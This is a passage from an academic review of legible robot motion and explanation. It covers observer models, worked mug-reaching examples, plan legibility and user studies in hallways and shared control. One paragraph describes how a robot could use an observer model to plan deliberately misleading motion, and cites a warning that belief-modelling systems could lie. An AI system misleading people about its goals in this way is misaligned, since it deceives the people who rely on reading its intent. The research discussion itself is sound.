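Here $T$ is the total duration, and $p(t)$ is the probability of $G^*$ given the part of the path that the observer has seen by time $t$. The weights $w(t)$ add up to one over the whole movement and are larger early on. One choice is to make $w(t)$ proportional to $T - t$, so that the weight falls linearly to zero as the hand arrives. Without this weighting, a path that left the goal unclear at first and then made it obvious could score as well as one that made it clear from the start. Early clarity is more useful because the person still has time to object or move out of the way.

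*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) uses Bayes' rule to distinguish predictable from legible motion. Predictable motion maximises the probability of the path given the goal, and legible motion maximises the probability of the goal given the path. The two coincide when an efficient path to the true goal would be very unlikely for any other goal. For example, if a robot in a corridor may be heading for either end, driving straight towards its goal is both the most efficient and the clearest motion. It is much harder for a path to be both efficient and clear when the possible goals are two mugs standing side by side, because the efficient paths to them are similar.

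### Two mugs

Put both mugs 10 units from the hand's starting point and 3.24 units apart. Take path length as the cost, and let the observer think both mugs equally likely at first. If the hand moves straight towards the left mug, then by the time it is 5 units away, it is 5.5 units from the right mug. It has made 5 units of progress towards the left mug and 4.5 towards the right, so

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{-5}}{e^{-5} + e^{-5.5}} = 0.62$$

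The hand is halfway there and the observer is still close to guessing. Now let it swing out to the left first, through a point 5 units from the left mug and 7 from the right:

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{-5}}{e^{-5} + e^{-7}} = 0.88$$

This detour lengthens the whole path from 10 to 11.5 units and makes it less predictable. The straight path's predictability score is $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, times as high.

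The detour helps throughout the movement if the hand moves at constant speed:

| Share of the path completed | P(left), straight path | P(left), detour |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| One half | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Three quarters | 0.78 | 0.91 |

A rough version of the legibility score, which weights these three moments 3, 2 and 1, is 0.61 for the straight path and 0.76 for the detour.

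These figures are for someone with no idea which mug to expect, such as a person who has just walked in. The person who asked for the left mug already expects the hand to go left. If they start with a probability of 0.8 for the left mug, the straight path raises it to 0.87 and the detour to 0.97, so the detour adds little.

The detour adds much more when the robot has misheard. Suppose the robot is heading for the right-hand mug, and the person gives that mug a probability of only 0.2 before the hand moves. On the straight path, with 5 units to go, the person gives it 0.29 and still thinks the robot heard the request correctly. If the robot makes the mirror-image detour, the person gives it 0.65 and has good reason to object.

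However, the formula assumes that the robot has a definite goal. A robot that gives the left mug a probability of 0.55 and the right 0.45 could make the same detour as one that is certain, so the observer couldn't tell how certain the robot is. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) addresses this for robots that share control with a user and have no goals of their own. The robot's movement shows its best guess about what the user wants, and the amount of control it takes shows how confident it is in that guess.

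### An inattentive observer

People near a robot are often talking, carrying things or looking at a phone. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by a parameter $\lambda$ that divides the costs:

$$P(G \mid \xi) = \frac{\exp(-C(\xi, G)/\lambda)}{\sum_{G'} \exp(-C(\xi, G')/\lambda)}$$

As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the observer assigns every goal the same probability, whatever the robot does. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the observer becomes certain that the robot's goal is the one with the lowest cost.

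The earlier mug figures correspond to $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 4$, the half-unit difference on the straight path counts as an eighth of a unit, and P(left) falls from 0.62 to 0.53. On the detour, it falls from 0.88 to 0.62. A distracted observer therefore learns as much from the detour as an attentive one learns from the straight path. But the detour now raises P(left) by only 9 percentage points, down from 26, and the robot still has to travel the extra distance.

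These numbers have two limitations. First, $\lambda$ can't be separated from the unit of length. Measuring in units four times as long has exactly the same effect as setting $\lambda$ to 4, so only data from people can show how many centimetres of detour would make a real person 88 per cent sure. Second, $\lambda$ applies the same vagueness throughout the reach, whereas a distracted person often misses part of it. Someone who looks up from their phone halfway through has missed the early part, which the legibility score rewards most.

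### When the observer model is wrong

Suppose the person believes that there is a third mug on the table, 10 units from the starting point and to the left of the other two, with equal spacing between neighboring mugs. This belief may be false, for example because somebody has since removed the mug. But the robot plans for an observer who has only two mugs in mind.

On the straight path, the hand is 5.5 units from both the right mug and the imagined one when it is 5 units from the left mug, and P(left) is 0.45. The detour takes the hand to within 3.65 units of the imagined mug:

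$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{-5}}{e^{-5} + e^{-7} + e^{-3.65}} = 0.20$$

The movement raises P(left) from 0.62 to 0.88 for one observer but lowers it from 0.45 to 0.20 for the observer who imagines another mug, and who now gives that mug a probability of 0.77. Dragan and Srinivasa found that the most legible path to a goal between two others is the predictable one, so a robot whose model included the imagined mug would have gone straight.

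If the hand swings out far enough, an observer may also stop comparing goals and decide that the robot is broken or is doing something unrelated to mugs. The formula can't represent this, because it divides all the probability among the listed goals. In the mug example, P(left) can't exceed 0.96 however much the robot exaggerates, because no point is more than 3.24 units closer to one mug than to the other. Dragan and Srinivasa use a different cost in their own two-goal example, the sum of squared velocities. They prove that a little more exaggeration then always improves the score, so without a constraint the optimiser keeps pushing the path further out.

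Their remedy is to maximise legibility only among paths whose cost is at most some limit $\beta$, which they call a trust region:

$$C[\xi] \le \beta$$

Designers have to find $\beta$ by testing how far a robot can exaggerate its motion before real observers get worse at guessing its goal. This limit protects against bizarre movements, but not against a wrong list of goals. For example, a limit of 11.5 units would still allow the detour that misled the person who had the third mug in mind.

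Another possible mistake is to list the wrong kind of goal. Goyal and colleagues point out that a pedestrian who meets a robot in a corridor cares little about its destination and wants to know which side it will pass on. To signal its destination, the robot drives straight down the middle, which doesn't indicate the side. In their hallway experiment, people moved more smoothly when the robot signalled the side instead.

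### Legible task plans

The same reasoning applies to a sequence of actions. Suppose a robot can make tea or coffee, and each takes six steps. Filling the kettle first fits both plans, so an observer can't tell from it which drink the robot is making. Fetching the tea caddy first fits only the tea plan, because a robot that then made coffee would have to put the caddy back, taking eight steps in all.

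Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, measure how rational the observed actions $\pi$ are for a goal $G$ by dividing the cost of the best plan by the cost of the best plan that includes those actions:

$$R(\pi, G) = \frac{\text{cost of the best plan for } G}{\text{cost of the best plan for } G \text{ that includes } \pi}$$

They then make the probability of the actions proportional to $\exp(R/\tau)$, where $\tau$ has a similar role to $\lambda$. After the robot fetches the caddy, $R$ is 1 for tea and 0.75 for coffee. With equal priors and $\tau = 0.1$, the probability of tea is 0.92. The robot had to fetch the caddy anyway, so changing the order makes its goal more legible without adding any actions.

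Persiani and Hellström found that more legible plans are usually longer. They tested their method on nine standard planning problems, such as logistics and stacking blocks, using simulated observers. With no penalty for length, the most legible plans in the kitchen problem scored 43 per cent higher on legibility than the best ordinary plans and were 26 per cent longer. In the blocks problem they scored 2.4 times as high but were more than six times as long, partly because the planner could repeat loops of actions that favoured the true goal. A small penalty for length cut the blocks plans to about 2.5 times the ordinary length and the legibility gain to 24 per cent, and a larger penalty removed the gain. They leave to future work whether their formula matches how people judge legibility.

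Persiani and Hellström's main theoretical point is that a robot should use the observer's picture of the world to predict how its moves will be interpreted. In their example, a rescue robot searches a building while a commander follows it on a map that doesn't show the obstacles the robot has detected. To be legible, the robot has to work out what each move would suggest to someone who thinks the floor is clear, while still getting past the real obstacles. They describe this as second-order theory of mind, in which the robot estimates what the commander thinks the robot is trying to do.

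### Showing what a robot values

A person who knows a robot's goal may still not know how it will behave in a new situation. A car that values safety far above speed will brake and merge behind another car, where a more aggressive one would accelerate and cut in ahead. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) studied how a robot can teach people such priorities by example.

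They describe a robot's objective as a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars, and write $\theta$ for the weights. The robot always does what is best according to its true weights $\theta^*$. What it can choose is the situations $E_1, \dots, E_n$ in which people see it act. It looks for those in which its behaviour $\xi_{E_i}$ would lead an observer to give the true weights the highest probability:

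$$P(\theta^* \mid \xi_{E_1}, \dots, \xi_{E_n}) \propto P(\theta^*) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_{E_i} \mid \theta^*)$$

Watching a car on an empty road tells an observer little about whether it is cautious or aggressive, because both kinds of car drive the same way there. The observer learns more from watching it merge into heavy traffic, where the two behave differently. Similarly, a careful robot arm and a hasty one in a kitchen take the same path across an empty table, and differ only when a full glass is in the way.

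The result depends on how precisely people reason. A perfect reasoner who sees the arm go round the glass knows that a hasty arm would have moved differently, and immediately rules out that objective. Huang and colleagues doubted that people can tell the best path from one nearly as good. In one of their alternative models, the observer only considers an objective less likely, by a factor of $e^{-\lambda d}$, where $d$ is the distance between what the observer saw and what that objective would have produced. (A higher $\lambda$ makes this observer more discerning, which is the opposite of the effect of Goyal's $\lambda$.) If $\lambda d$ is 2 and both objectives were equally likely at first, one demonstration raises the probability of "careful" to 0.88 and a second raises it to 0.98, but a robot that assumed a perfect reasoner would have stopped after the first.

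Huang and colleagues compared several such models in a user study about driving by measuring how well people anticipated what the car would do in new situations. One approximate model produced significantly better examples than the model of a perfect reasoner, and the other approximate models did about as well as the perfect-reasoner model. People also learned more when the examples covered the full range of the car's strategies, so a car that sometimes cuts in and sometimes waits has to demonstrate both. These results only weakly support modelling people's limitations, because most of the approximate models brought no clear benefit.

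### Correcting the person's model

So far the robot has changed its behaviour to suit the observer. It can also keep its plan and correct the observer's beliefs that make the plan look odd. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017), the robot has a model $M^R$ of the task, which covers the starting situation, the goal, and each action's requirements, effects and cost. The person has a model $M^H$ of the same things. The robot's plan $\pi^*$ is the best one in $M^R$ but may look wasteful or pointless in $M^H$. An explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model after which the plan makes sense.

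Their example uses the Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To carry a block across a room, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about the risk expects three steps and wonders why there are four. Their model differs from the robot's in three facts:

- driving requires a tucked arm;
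- driving requires a lowered torso;
- tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The robot could state all three, but the first is enough. Once the person knows that driving requires a tucked arm, the four-step plan is the best one they can think of too. Chakraborti and colleagues call the shortest sufficient correction a minimally complete explanation:

$$\min_{\hat{M}} \; |\Gamma(\hat{M}) \,\Delta\, \Gamma(M^H)| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi^*, \hat{M}) = C^*_{\hat{M}}$$

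Here $\hat{M}$ is the person's model after the correction, $\Gamma$ lists the facts in a model, and $\Delta$ gives the facts that appear in only one of two lists. The condition on the right requires the robot's plan to be as good as the best plan in the corrected model. Their software searches for the answer by changing one fact in the person's model at a time. Each change must make the person's model match the robot's on that fact, so a correction can omit facts but can't include invented ones.

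A short explanation can stop making sense of a robot's plan once the person learns more about the robot. For example, the person may later learn that driving requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers it. In their model, the robot now sets off with its torso still raised, so the plan looks like a mistake. Mentioning at the start that tucking the arm also lowers the torso would have prevented this. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further true correction to the person's model can invalidate it. Monotonic explanations tend to be longer, so the designer has to decide whether the extra stability is worth the person's time.

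The method makes the strong assumptions that the robot knows the person's model, which in practice it would have to learn, and that the person plans as well as the robot's software. Shortness is also an imperfect guide to which explanation people want. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that there can be several shortest explanations, and cites evidence that people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

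### Does an explanation need an observer model?

The inference claim has implications only for designers, but many researchers also want the robot itself to model the person. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) reports the view that an explainable robot must be able to estimate what a person is thinking and present its ideas in a form the person can easily interpret. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) also holds that an explanation should suit its listener, just as a doctor explains a diagnosis in more technical terms to a colleague than to the patient.

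One objection is that the robot could simply announce its goal truthfully. If it says "I'm taking the left mug", it doesn't need a curved path to signal its goal, and it doesn't matter how the person interprets curves. Suppose the person only half hears the announcement and gives the left mug a probability of 0.9 and the right mug and the imagined mug 0.05 each. With 5 units to go, P(left) is 0.94 on the straight path and 0.82 on the misleading detour, where it would be 0.20 without the announcement. In this example, a truthful announcement helps more than any choice of path, and it makes a wrong observer model much less harmful.

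Observer models are also guesses, and Dragan, who helped develop them, accepts that nobody can give a robot a perfect model of each person in advance. When she and Srinivasa asked five people how they expected a robot to reach for a bottle, all five described different movements, for different reasons, and no single cost function fits them all. Two worried about the object next to the bottle, but one thought the hand was too big to fit past it and the other thought a robot would be more careful than a human. Even a correct model of the person may not be enough. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), an empirical study that shares its main title with the earlier paper, describes using such a model in explanation as a challenge in itself.

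A robot can also use an observer model to mislead people about its goal. For example, a robot reaching for the left mug can first pass through a point 7 units from it and 5 from the right mug, which lowers P(left) to 0.12. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses Dragan's observer model to plan both legible and illegible motion. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) built software with a single setting that adjusts motion from highly ambiguous to highly legible, though they tested it only in simulation and without human participants. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that a system able to model what people believe can use that ability to lie to them.

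But truthful disclosure also depends on assumptions about the listener. "The left mug" is ambiguous if the person and the robot face each other across the table. Somebody has to decide whether to mention the mug, the handle, the kettle or the robot's 0.55 confidence, and whether to do it before or after the hand moves. Even the Fetch robot's full list of three facts requires knowing the person's model, because it lists the differences between that model and the robot's own. Without an observer model, the robot would have to recite everything in its own model, most of which the person already knows. True disclosure can also fail to help, as happened in one experiment on judging what a robot can see.

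Letting people ask questions is a better alternative. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats a question such as "why didn't you go the other way round the kettle?" as a constraint on the planning problem. The robot can make a new plan that goes the other way and compare it with the original. The question shows which part of the plan puzzles the person, so the robot doesn't have to guess which fact they are missing. But people ask only when they notice something odd, and the person who is 77 per cent sure that the hand is going to an imaginary mug may see nothing to ask about.

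The objection therefore counts against relying on one detailed guess about the observer, but it doesn't show that a designer can avoid guessing. The uncertainty about the observer can go into the calculation. Let $p$ be the probability that the person has the third mug in mind. The detour gives a higher average P(left) than the straight path if

$$0.88(1-p) + 0.20p > 0.62(1-p) + 0.45p$$

which holds as long as $p$ is below about one half. A designer who is 80 per cent sure that people see only two mugs should choose the detour on this measure, despite being unsure. If a confident mistake is worse than honest doubt, for example because the person will reach across the robot's path, the detour is worth the risk only at a lower value of $p$. In that case the robot would do better to go straight and say which mug it is taking.

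## Experiments on reading a robot's goal from its movement

### Watching a reach

Dragan's observer model predicts that people will recognise the target of a reach sooner if the hand curves away from the other objects. In 2013, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa tested this prediction on 432 people recruited online. Participants watched videos of a reach towards one of two objects that stood close together. Dragan and Srinivasa describe the experiment in detail.

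The researchers used three actors: a dot on a screen, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, and a human. They made two videos of each actor, one showing a path that the model scored as more predictable and the other a path that it scored as more legible. To remove other cues that might have revealed the goal, they kept HERB's elbow, fingers and timing the same in both videos and kept the human's head out of the frame so that viewers couldn't follow the human's gaze.

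Some participants had to stop the video as soon as they thought they knew the robot's goal. Wrong answers scored zero, and correct answers scored more the earlier they came. The legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable paths 5.73, while random answers would have averaged 2.5. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of path accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores. One likely reason is that the two types of path were similar. On the model's scale, HERB's legible path scored 0.67 for legibility and its predictable path 0.63, so the model predicted only a small advantage.

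Other participants rated predictability. They knew the goal, drew the path they expected, then watched a video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched their drawing. The predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher on average. The gap was clear for the dot, and Dragan and Srinivasa report it for the human as well, though the p-value they print, 0.28, would not be significant and may be a misprint. They found no gap for HERB, where participants' drawings were split between straight lines and curves much like the legible path.

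So the predicted conflict between clear and expected movement did not appear for the only physical robot in the test. In the kitchen, the detour towards the left mug counts as unpredictable only because the model's observer expects the hand to go straight. People seem to expect a dot to move straight, but not a large machine with unfamiliar joints. An early swing by a robot like HERB may not surprise people much, at least until they have seen it reach a few times.

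Participants knew the two possible objects and only had to name the one the robot was reaching for. This makes for a fair comparison of two paths, because everyone faces the same choice. But it can't show how early a person would recognise the goal in a kitchen full of objects if they hadn't been told what the robot might be reaching for.

### Too much exaggeration

In a second experiment from 2013, Dragan and Srinivasa varied how far the robot's path could depart from the expected one. Some departure was often necessary to convey the goal, but beyond a certain point it confused people and made them less sure what the robot was doing. Their belief that the robot was pursuing neither goal also grew significantly.

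Someone who has to choose between two objects will pick one even if they think the robot is broken. Researchers who want to find the point where exaggeration stops working therefore have to offer "neither" as an answer or ask people how confident they are.

A robot is most likely to reach this limit when the possible goals are close together, because it then most needs to exaggerate its movement. Obstacles add to the problem. When Dragan and Srinivasa added one to their model, the legible path passed much closer to it than an observer would expect. In the kitchen, a robot hand that skims the kettle might show very clearly that it is reaching for the left mug and still alarm the person.

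### Motion learned from examples

The limit on exaggeration matters for newer methods that learn legible motion from examples, because engineers can score the results with a formula without asking anyone to watch. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) starts with a diffusion policy, a neural network that turns random noise into a movement in small steps. It adds software that makes the movement more expressive if another possible goal lies inside an ellipse drawn around the robot's route, and more direct if none does.

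Their clarity score is higher when the arm stays farther from the wrong goal, especially early in the movement. When a simulated arm had to reach for one of two blocks in an ambiguous scene, the added software raised clarity from 0.52 to 0.70 but lowered efficiency from 0.67 to 0.43. When the blocks were far enough apart for the goal to be obvious, the software raised efficiency from 0.65 to 0.80. The software therefore makes the arm's goal clearer when the scene is ambiguous and avoids unnecessary detours when it is not.

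These scores don't show that a person would recognise the goal sooner. The clarity measure never penalises extra distance, so it can't detect the confusion that Dragan and Srinivasa observed. On a scale where 1 is the highest value in the training examples and 0 the lowest, an earlier method called Legibility Diffuser averaged 1.06 for clarity in unambiguous navigation scenes and −0.07 for efficiency. On average, its routes were therefore clearer by this measure and less efficient than any example it had learned from. An observer might find such a route very clear or think the robot was lost.

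Jacquet Crétides and colleagues also ran their software on a real arm, but left studies with observers to future work. Shi and colleagues, whose software can make motion more or less legible on request, also plan to involve participants. They rank example paths with a formula and treat the middle of the ranking as the most predictable motion. This assumption is convenient for training a network, but only observers can confirm that they would expect the robot to move that way.

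### On video and in a museum

Videos leave out motor noise, passing visitors and awkward viewing angles. To find out how much this matters, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) showed the same signals to people online and to visitors at the Deutsches Museum in Munich (*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*). They analysed answers from 97 people online and recruited 139 at the museum.

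The robot was a wheeled base with a strip of LEDs. In one condition, it signalled with the LEDs alone. In the other, a small humanoid robot called NAO sat on the base and used gestures, head turns and speech. The five messages were that the robot was idle, that it needed attention, that it was about to turn, that it had an internal error, and that its path was blocked. After each signal, participants chose its meaning from six options. None of the signals was a legible path in Dragan's sense, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect of the setting than of how robots should move.

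The average score for interpreting signals correctly was 0.65 online and 0.35 in the museum. Schreiter and colleagues describe the drop as largest for the LEDs, though they report no test of whether the two kinds of signal lost different amounts. Across both settings, gesture and speech did better on each of these messages:

| Message | Correct with gesture and speech | Correct with LEDs |
|---|---|---|
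| Needs attention | 85% | 39% |
| About to turn | 77% | 33% |
| Internal error | 91% | 77% |

The paper concludes that the two methods are equally effective for simple states such as errors, but its test found a significant difference for those states too. The percentages for gesture and speech are also far above that method's overall score of 0.55. It is therefore safer to use the overall scores to compare settings than to read them as the share of messages people understood.

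Some of the drop in the museum may be due to the procedure. Online participants could replay each video, whereas visitors watched live in groups of 5 to 30. The two samples were also made up of different people, recruited in different ways. Even so, a signal that people understand on video may not work as well in public. The researchers had screened off the museum area to reduce distractions, so the signal could be even harder to read in a busy corridor.

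The blocked path shows how much a score can depend on the answers offered. When the LEDs pulsed red, 77 per cent of participants said that the robot was reporting an error, compared with 54 per cent for gesture and speech and 28 per cent for gesture alone. However, "the path is blocked" was not among the options. NAO asked people to clear the obstacle, so a participant who answered that the robot was trying to get attention had understood it well enough. The red light was also similar to the one for an internal error, so someone could classify it correctly and still not know whether to call a technician or move the forklift blocking the path.

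### Working beside the robot

People who work with a robot need to recognise its goal to choose their own next action. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan gives the example of two people clearing a table. When one reaches for the empty water bottle, the other starts reaching for the plate next to it. If the second person guesses wrong, both may reach for the same object, whereas a wrong guess in a video experiment has no such consequence.

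In 2015, Dragan, Bauman, Forlizzi and Srinivasa studied people doing a physical task with a robot in a shared workspace. They compared legible, predictable and functional motion. Functional motion reaches the goal and avoids collisions but is planned without regard to how it looks. Collaboration was most efficient and fluent with legible motion, less so with predictable motion, and least with functional motion. People also strongly preferred working with the legible robot and trusted it more.

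The difference between legible and predictable motion was smaller than the difference between predictable and functional motion. This suggests that a designer's first priority is to stop the robot from taking odd routes. A planner that only avoids collisions may send the arm round in a strange loop, and anyone watching has to work out whether something is wrong. Once the arm moves as people expect, exaggerating its path adds a smaller benefit.

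This is stronger evidence for legible motion than the videos, because participants had a reason to use what they inferred. But it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from recognising the goal early, since a team may also work faster when the person feels at ease next to the arm and doesn't keep stopping to watch it.

### Passing in a hallway

Goyal and colleagues tested whether pedestrians benefit more from a signal of which side a robot will pass on than from a signal of its destination. They used room dividers to build a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. Participants walked back and forth to put coloured stickers on a pad at each end, while a wheeled robot drove in the opposite direction at 0.33 metres per second.

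The 45 participants each completed five trials of about 80 seconds, one for each method of steering the robot:

- Destination: the robot favoured motion that pointed clearly to its end of the hallway.
- Fixed side: it signalled a passing side that the researchers had assigned at random.
- Adaptive side: it predicted which side the person would take and signalled the other.
- Social Momentum: it reinforced whichever passing side was already emerging from the two parties' movements.
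- No signal: it simply drove to its end and avoided collisions.

To measure how early each conflict was resolved, the researchers calculated at every moment how close the person and robot would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They counted the conflict as resolved once this distance reached 0.8 metres and didn't fall below that before the two were closest. "Conflict-resolution time" is the time left from that point until the two were closest, so a larger number is better. The researchers also estimated how much of the avoidance the robot did, and asked participants to rate it on nine-point scales.

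| Method | Conflict-resolution time (seconds) | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| No signal | 0.28 | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 0.08 | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

All three methods that signalled a side settled encounters significantly earlier than the destination signal or no signal. People also walked more steadily with each of the three. Their average acceleration, which is higher when they change speed abruptly, was significantly lower. The amount of unnecessary turning did not differ significantly.

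Signalling the destination was no better than signalling nothing, which makes sense because the person could already see that the robot was heading for the other end of the hallway. This may also explain why questionnaire ratings of how quickly and accurately participants could tell "where the robot wants to go" did not differ significantly between the five methods. The researchers had based this item on Dragan's work, where the robot's goal is an object on a table. In a hallway, participants may have taken it to be about the destination, which was obvious every time, rather than the passing side.

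Participants' ratings also didn't match their behaviour when the robot used a fixed side. They walked more smoothly than with no signal, and encounters were settled almost a second earlier, but they rated the two methods equally competent, at 5.05. Some complained that the robot didn't adapt to the way they walked. A robot can make it very clear that it will pass on the left and still annoy a person who was already on that side.

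The conflict-resolution times are weaker evidence about inference than they appear. Goyal and colleagues added the measure after the planned analysis, in which the questionnaire item had shown no difference. The calculation also depends on both the robot's movement and the person's, so if the robot swerves early, the predicted gap widens even if the person hasn't noticed anything. The robot did its largest share of the avoidance with Social Momentum, which also had the longest time, so its own swerving may explain some of the advantage. However, its share never reached a quarter, and people did the rest. People probably did recognise the passing side earlier, but the measure can't separate this from the robot's swerve. Researchers could test recognition directly by stopping some encounters halfway and asking people which side the robot would take.

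Local custom doesn't explain the benefit. Overall, people and robot followed the custom for which side to pass on in 69 per cent of encounters. The figure was 76 per cent without a signal and 81 per cent with the destination signal. With the fixed side, which the researchers had assigned at random, only about half of the encounters followed the custom, yet the two parties still coordinated better. For the two adaptive methods, the effect of clear signalling is harder to separate from that of politeness, because the robot gave people the side they seemed to want.

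The participants came from a university, had an average age of 22 and were fairly familiar with robots. They waited for a gong before each crossing, so the robot never surprised them. Someone who comes round a corner and meets a robot for the first time has less time to work out what it is doing.

### Distracted walkers

In a second study, Goyal and colleagues asked 45 new participants to do the same task while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. They tested Social Momentum, the adaptive side and no signal, and compared the results with those of the undistracted participants from the first study. Distracted participants reported a mental demand of 8.6 on a 21-point scale, compared with 4.1 for undistracted participants, and walked more slowly, averaging 0.96 metres per second compared with 1.11.

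Conflict-resolution time was 2.35 seconds with Social Momentum, 1.78 with the adaptive side and 0.81 with no signal, and all the differences were significant. People also walked significantly more smoothly with Social Momentum than with no signal. But their ratings of the robot did not differ significantly between the methods, so questionnaires alone would not have shown that signalling makes a difference to distracted people.

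One possible reason is that people listening to a passage have little attention left for judging a robot. Ratings of competence and discomfort varied less than in the first study, as if participants had simply decided the robot was fine. Goyal and colleagues also suggest that distracted people respond to movement at the edge of their attention without consciously working out what it means. In that case, the robot's motion would have been effective, but participants would not necessarily have inferred its intention.

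Conflict-resolution times were longer with distraction than without it for all three methods, which is odd because they should have been shorter if distraction had simply delayed people's recognition of the passing side. Slower walking explains only part of the increase. It gives the two parties about 12 per cent more time before they meet in the same stretch of hallway, but the time with Social Momentum rose by 44 per cent. The robot also accelerated more abruptly around distracted people, at 1.70 metres per second squared compared with 1.34, and did slightly more of the avoidance, possibly to compensate for people who weren't watching where they were going.

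Goyal and colleagues expected signalling to help more when people were distracted, but they found no evidence that it did. Their observer model, which represents distraction as blurring the person's beliefs, would suggest that the signal becomes less informative, but the experiment gave no sign of this either. Social Momentum settled encounters 1.35 seconds earlier than no signal for attentive people and 1.54 seconds earlier for distracted ones. However, a comparison between two separate groups of 45 could easily miss a moderate change in either direction.

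Social Momentum's advantage in smoothness seemed larger for people who walked faster, but the overall test of this pattern was not significant. The robot's speed is the main reason for caution about applying the results elsewhere. It moved at about a third of walking pace, so people may have been able to concentrate on the audio passage without fear of a collision. A faster robot would give a distracted person less time to respond to any signal.

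### Steering an arm together

In shared control, the person already knows the goal because it is their own, but they need to find out whether the robot has understood it. They can then decide whether to let go of the joystick or correct the robot. *Legible Shared Autonomy* tested whether legible motion, which reveals the robot's best guess about the user's goal, helps people make this decision.

In the first experiment, 20 participants used a game controller to move a circle on a screen towards one of two targets. The targets were so close together that they lay in almost the same direction from the starting point. The software inferred which target the person wanted and added its own movement to theirs. This assistance was direct, moderately legible or highly legible. Halfway through each trial the screen froze, and participants said whether the robot had understood their intention and which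 target it had inferred.

With direct assistance, participants named the inferred target correctly in 54 per cent of trials. This rose to 96 per cent with moderately legible motion and 99 per cent with highly legible motion. Because there were only two possible answers, someone with no idea would be right half the time. If people either knew the answer or guessed, and $k$ is the share who knew, the share of correct answers is

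$$c = k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

so $k = 2c - 1$. By this estimate, participants knew the inferred target in only 8 per cent of trials with direct assistance and in 92 per cent with moderately legible motion. This is a far larger effect than in the 2013 videos, perhaps because the two targets were almost impossible to tell apart without an exaggerated movement.

Participants also said the robot had understood them in 38 per cent of trials with direct assistance, and in 96 and 99 per cent with the legible versions. The paper doesn't report how often the robot had inferred the right target. If it nearly always had, participants could score well on the second question by naming their own target whenever the movement reassured them. They also faced the same two targets 15 times in one session, so they could have learned what a particular swing meant. Someone using an assistive arm at home would get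 far more practice, but with many more objects.

More legibility wasn't always better. Ratings of how intuitive the robot was rose from 3.9 out of 10 with direct assistance to 6.7 with moderate legibility and 8.4 with high legibility. Ratings of collaboration rose from 4.3 to 7.0 with moderate legibility and then stayed level. Some participants found the most legible version too assertive, even though participants could name the robot's goal almost every time. In reaching, by contrast, too much exaggeration made people unsure of the goal.

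A second experiment used a real robot arm and two small boxes 8 centimetres apart. The 15 participants rated legible assistance as more intuitive than direct assistance (8.3 compared with 5.1) and as better collaboration (8.2 compared with 5.3). They put 27 per cent less effort into steering, but each reach took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. The extra second is probably worthwhile for a person who finds a joystick tiring. The method is intended for people with motor impairments, though the paper gives no details of its participants beyond their number.

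For safety reasons, the researchers did not stop the real arm halfway to question participants. The second experiment therefore shows that participants liked legible assistance and steered less, but it does not show that they could identify the goal the arm had inferred. The robot takes full control when a participant lets go of the joystick, so letting go is sensible only if the robot has inferred the right goal.

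Neither experiment directly tested what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Legible motion should reveal the mistake sooner. But the same system gives the robot more control as it becomes more confident and gets closer to its chosen goal, reducing the person's share from 60 per cent to as little as 20. Someone who wanted the left-hand box could see early on that the arm was heading for the right-hand one and still have to push hard to turn it round. Their pushing would be new evidence about what they wanted, so the robot should become less confident and give some control back. Only a test with deliberate errors could show whether this would happen before the arm reached the wrong box.

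## Experiments on judging what a robot sees and believes

A person can recognise a robot's goal and still be unable to predict what it will do. Suppose someone asks a robot for the chipped mug, one of two on a table, and a child swaps the mugs while the robot is facing the door. The person knows that the robot is trying to bring the chipped mug, but it will reach for the right place only if it noticed the swap, and the person can't work that out from its goal alone.

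### The perceptual belief problem

In *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, Thellman and Ziemke (2021) named this difficulty. To understand why a robot acts as it does, people have to know what it has perceived, but most don't know how its sensors work. With another person, they can usually judge this from their own senses. If the mugs are in plain view from someone's chair, that person probably saw the swap. A robot's camera may capture less than an eye would in the same position, while a laser scanner may cover the whole room whichever way the robot's head is pointing.

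People who overestimate what a robot can sense may step into its path, expecting it to stop, while those who underestimate it may waste time describing things it has already detected. Thellman and Ziemke point out that the problem also makes it harder to talk about objects. For example, "the mug behind the kettle" is a useful description only if the robot can detect a mug there.

### Four experiments with a curtain

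To test whether people keep track of a robot's beliefs, researchers need a case where the robot's belief is false. If the robot is right about where a mug is, people can predict its reach just by looking at the mug, without considering what the robot believes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett outlined a test using false beliefs in 1978, and psychologists turned it into an experiment known as the false-belief task. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, argued that the task would suit research on robots too.

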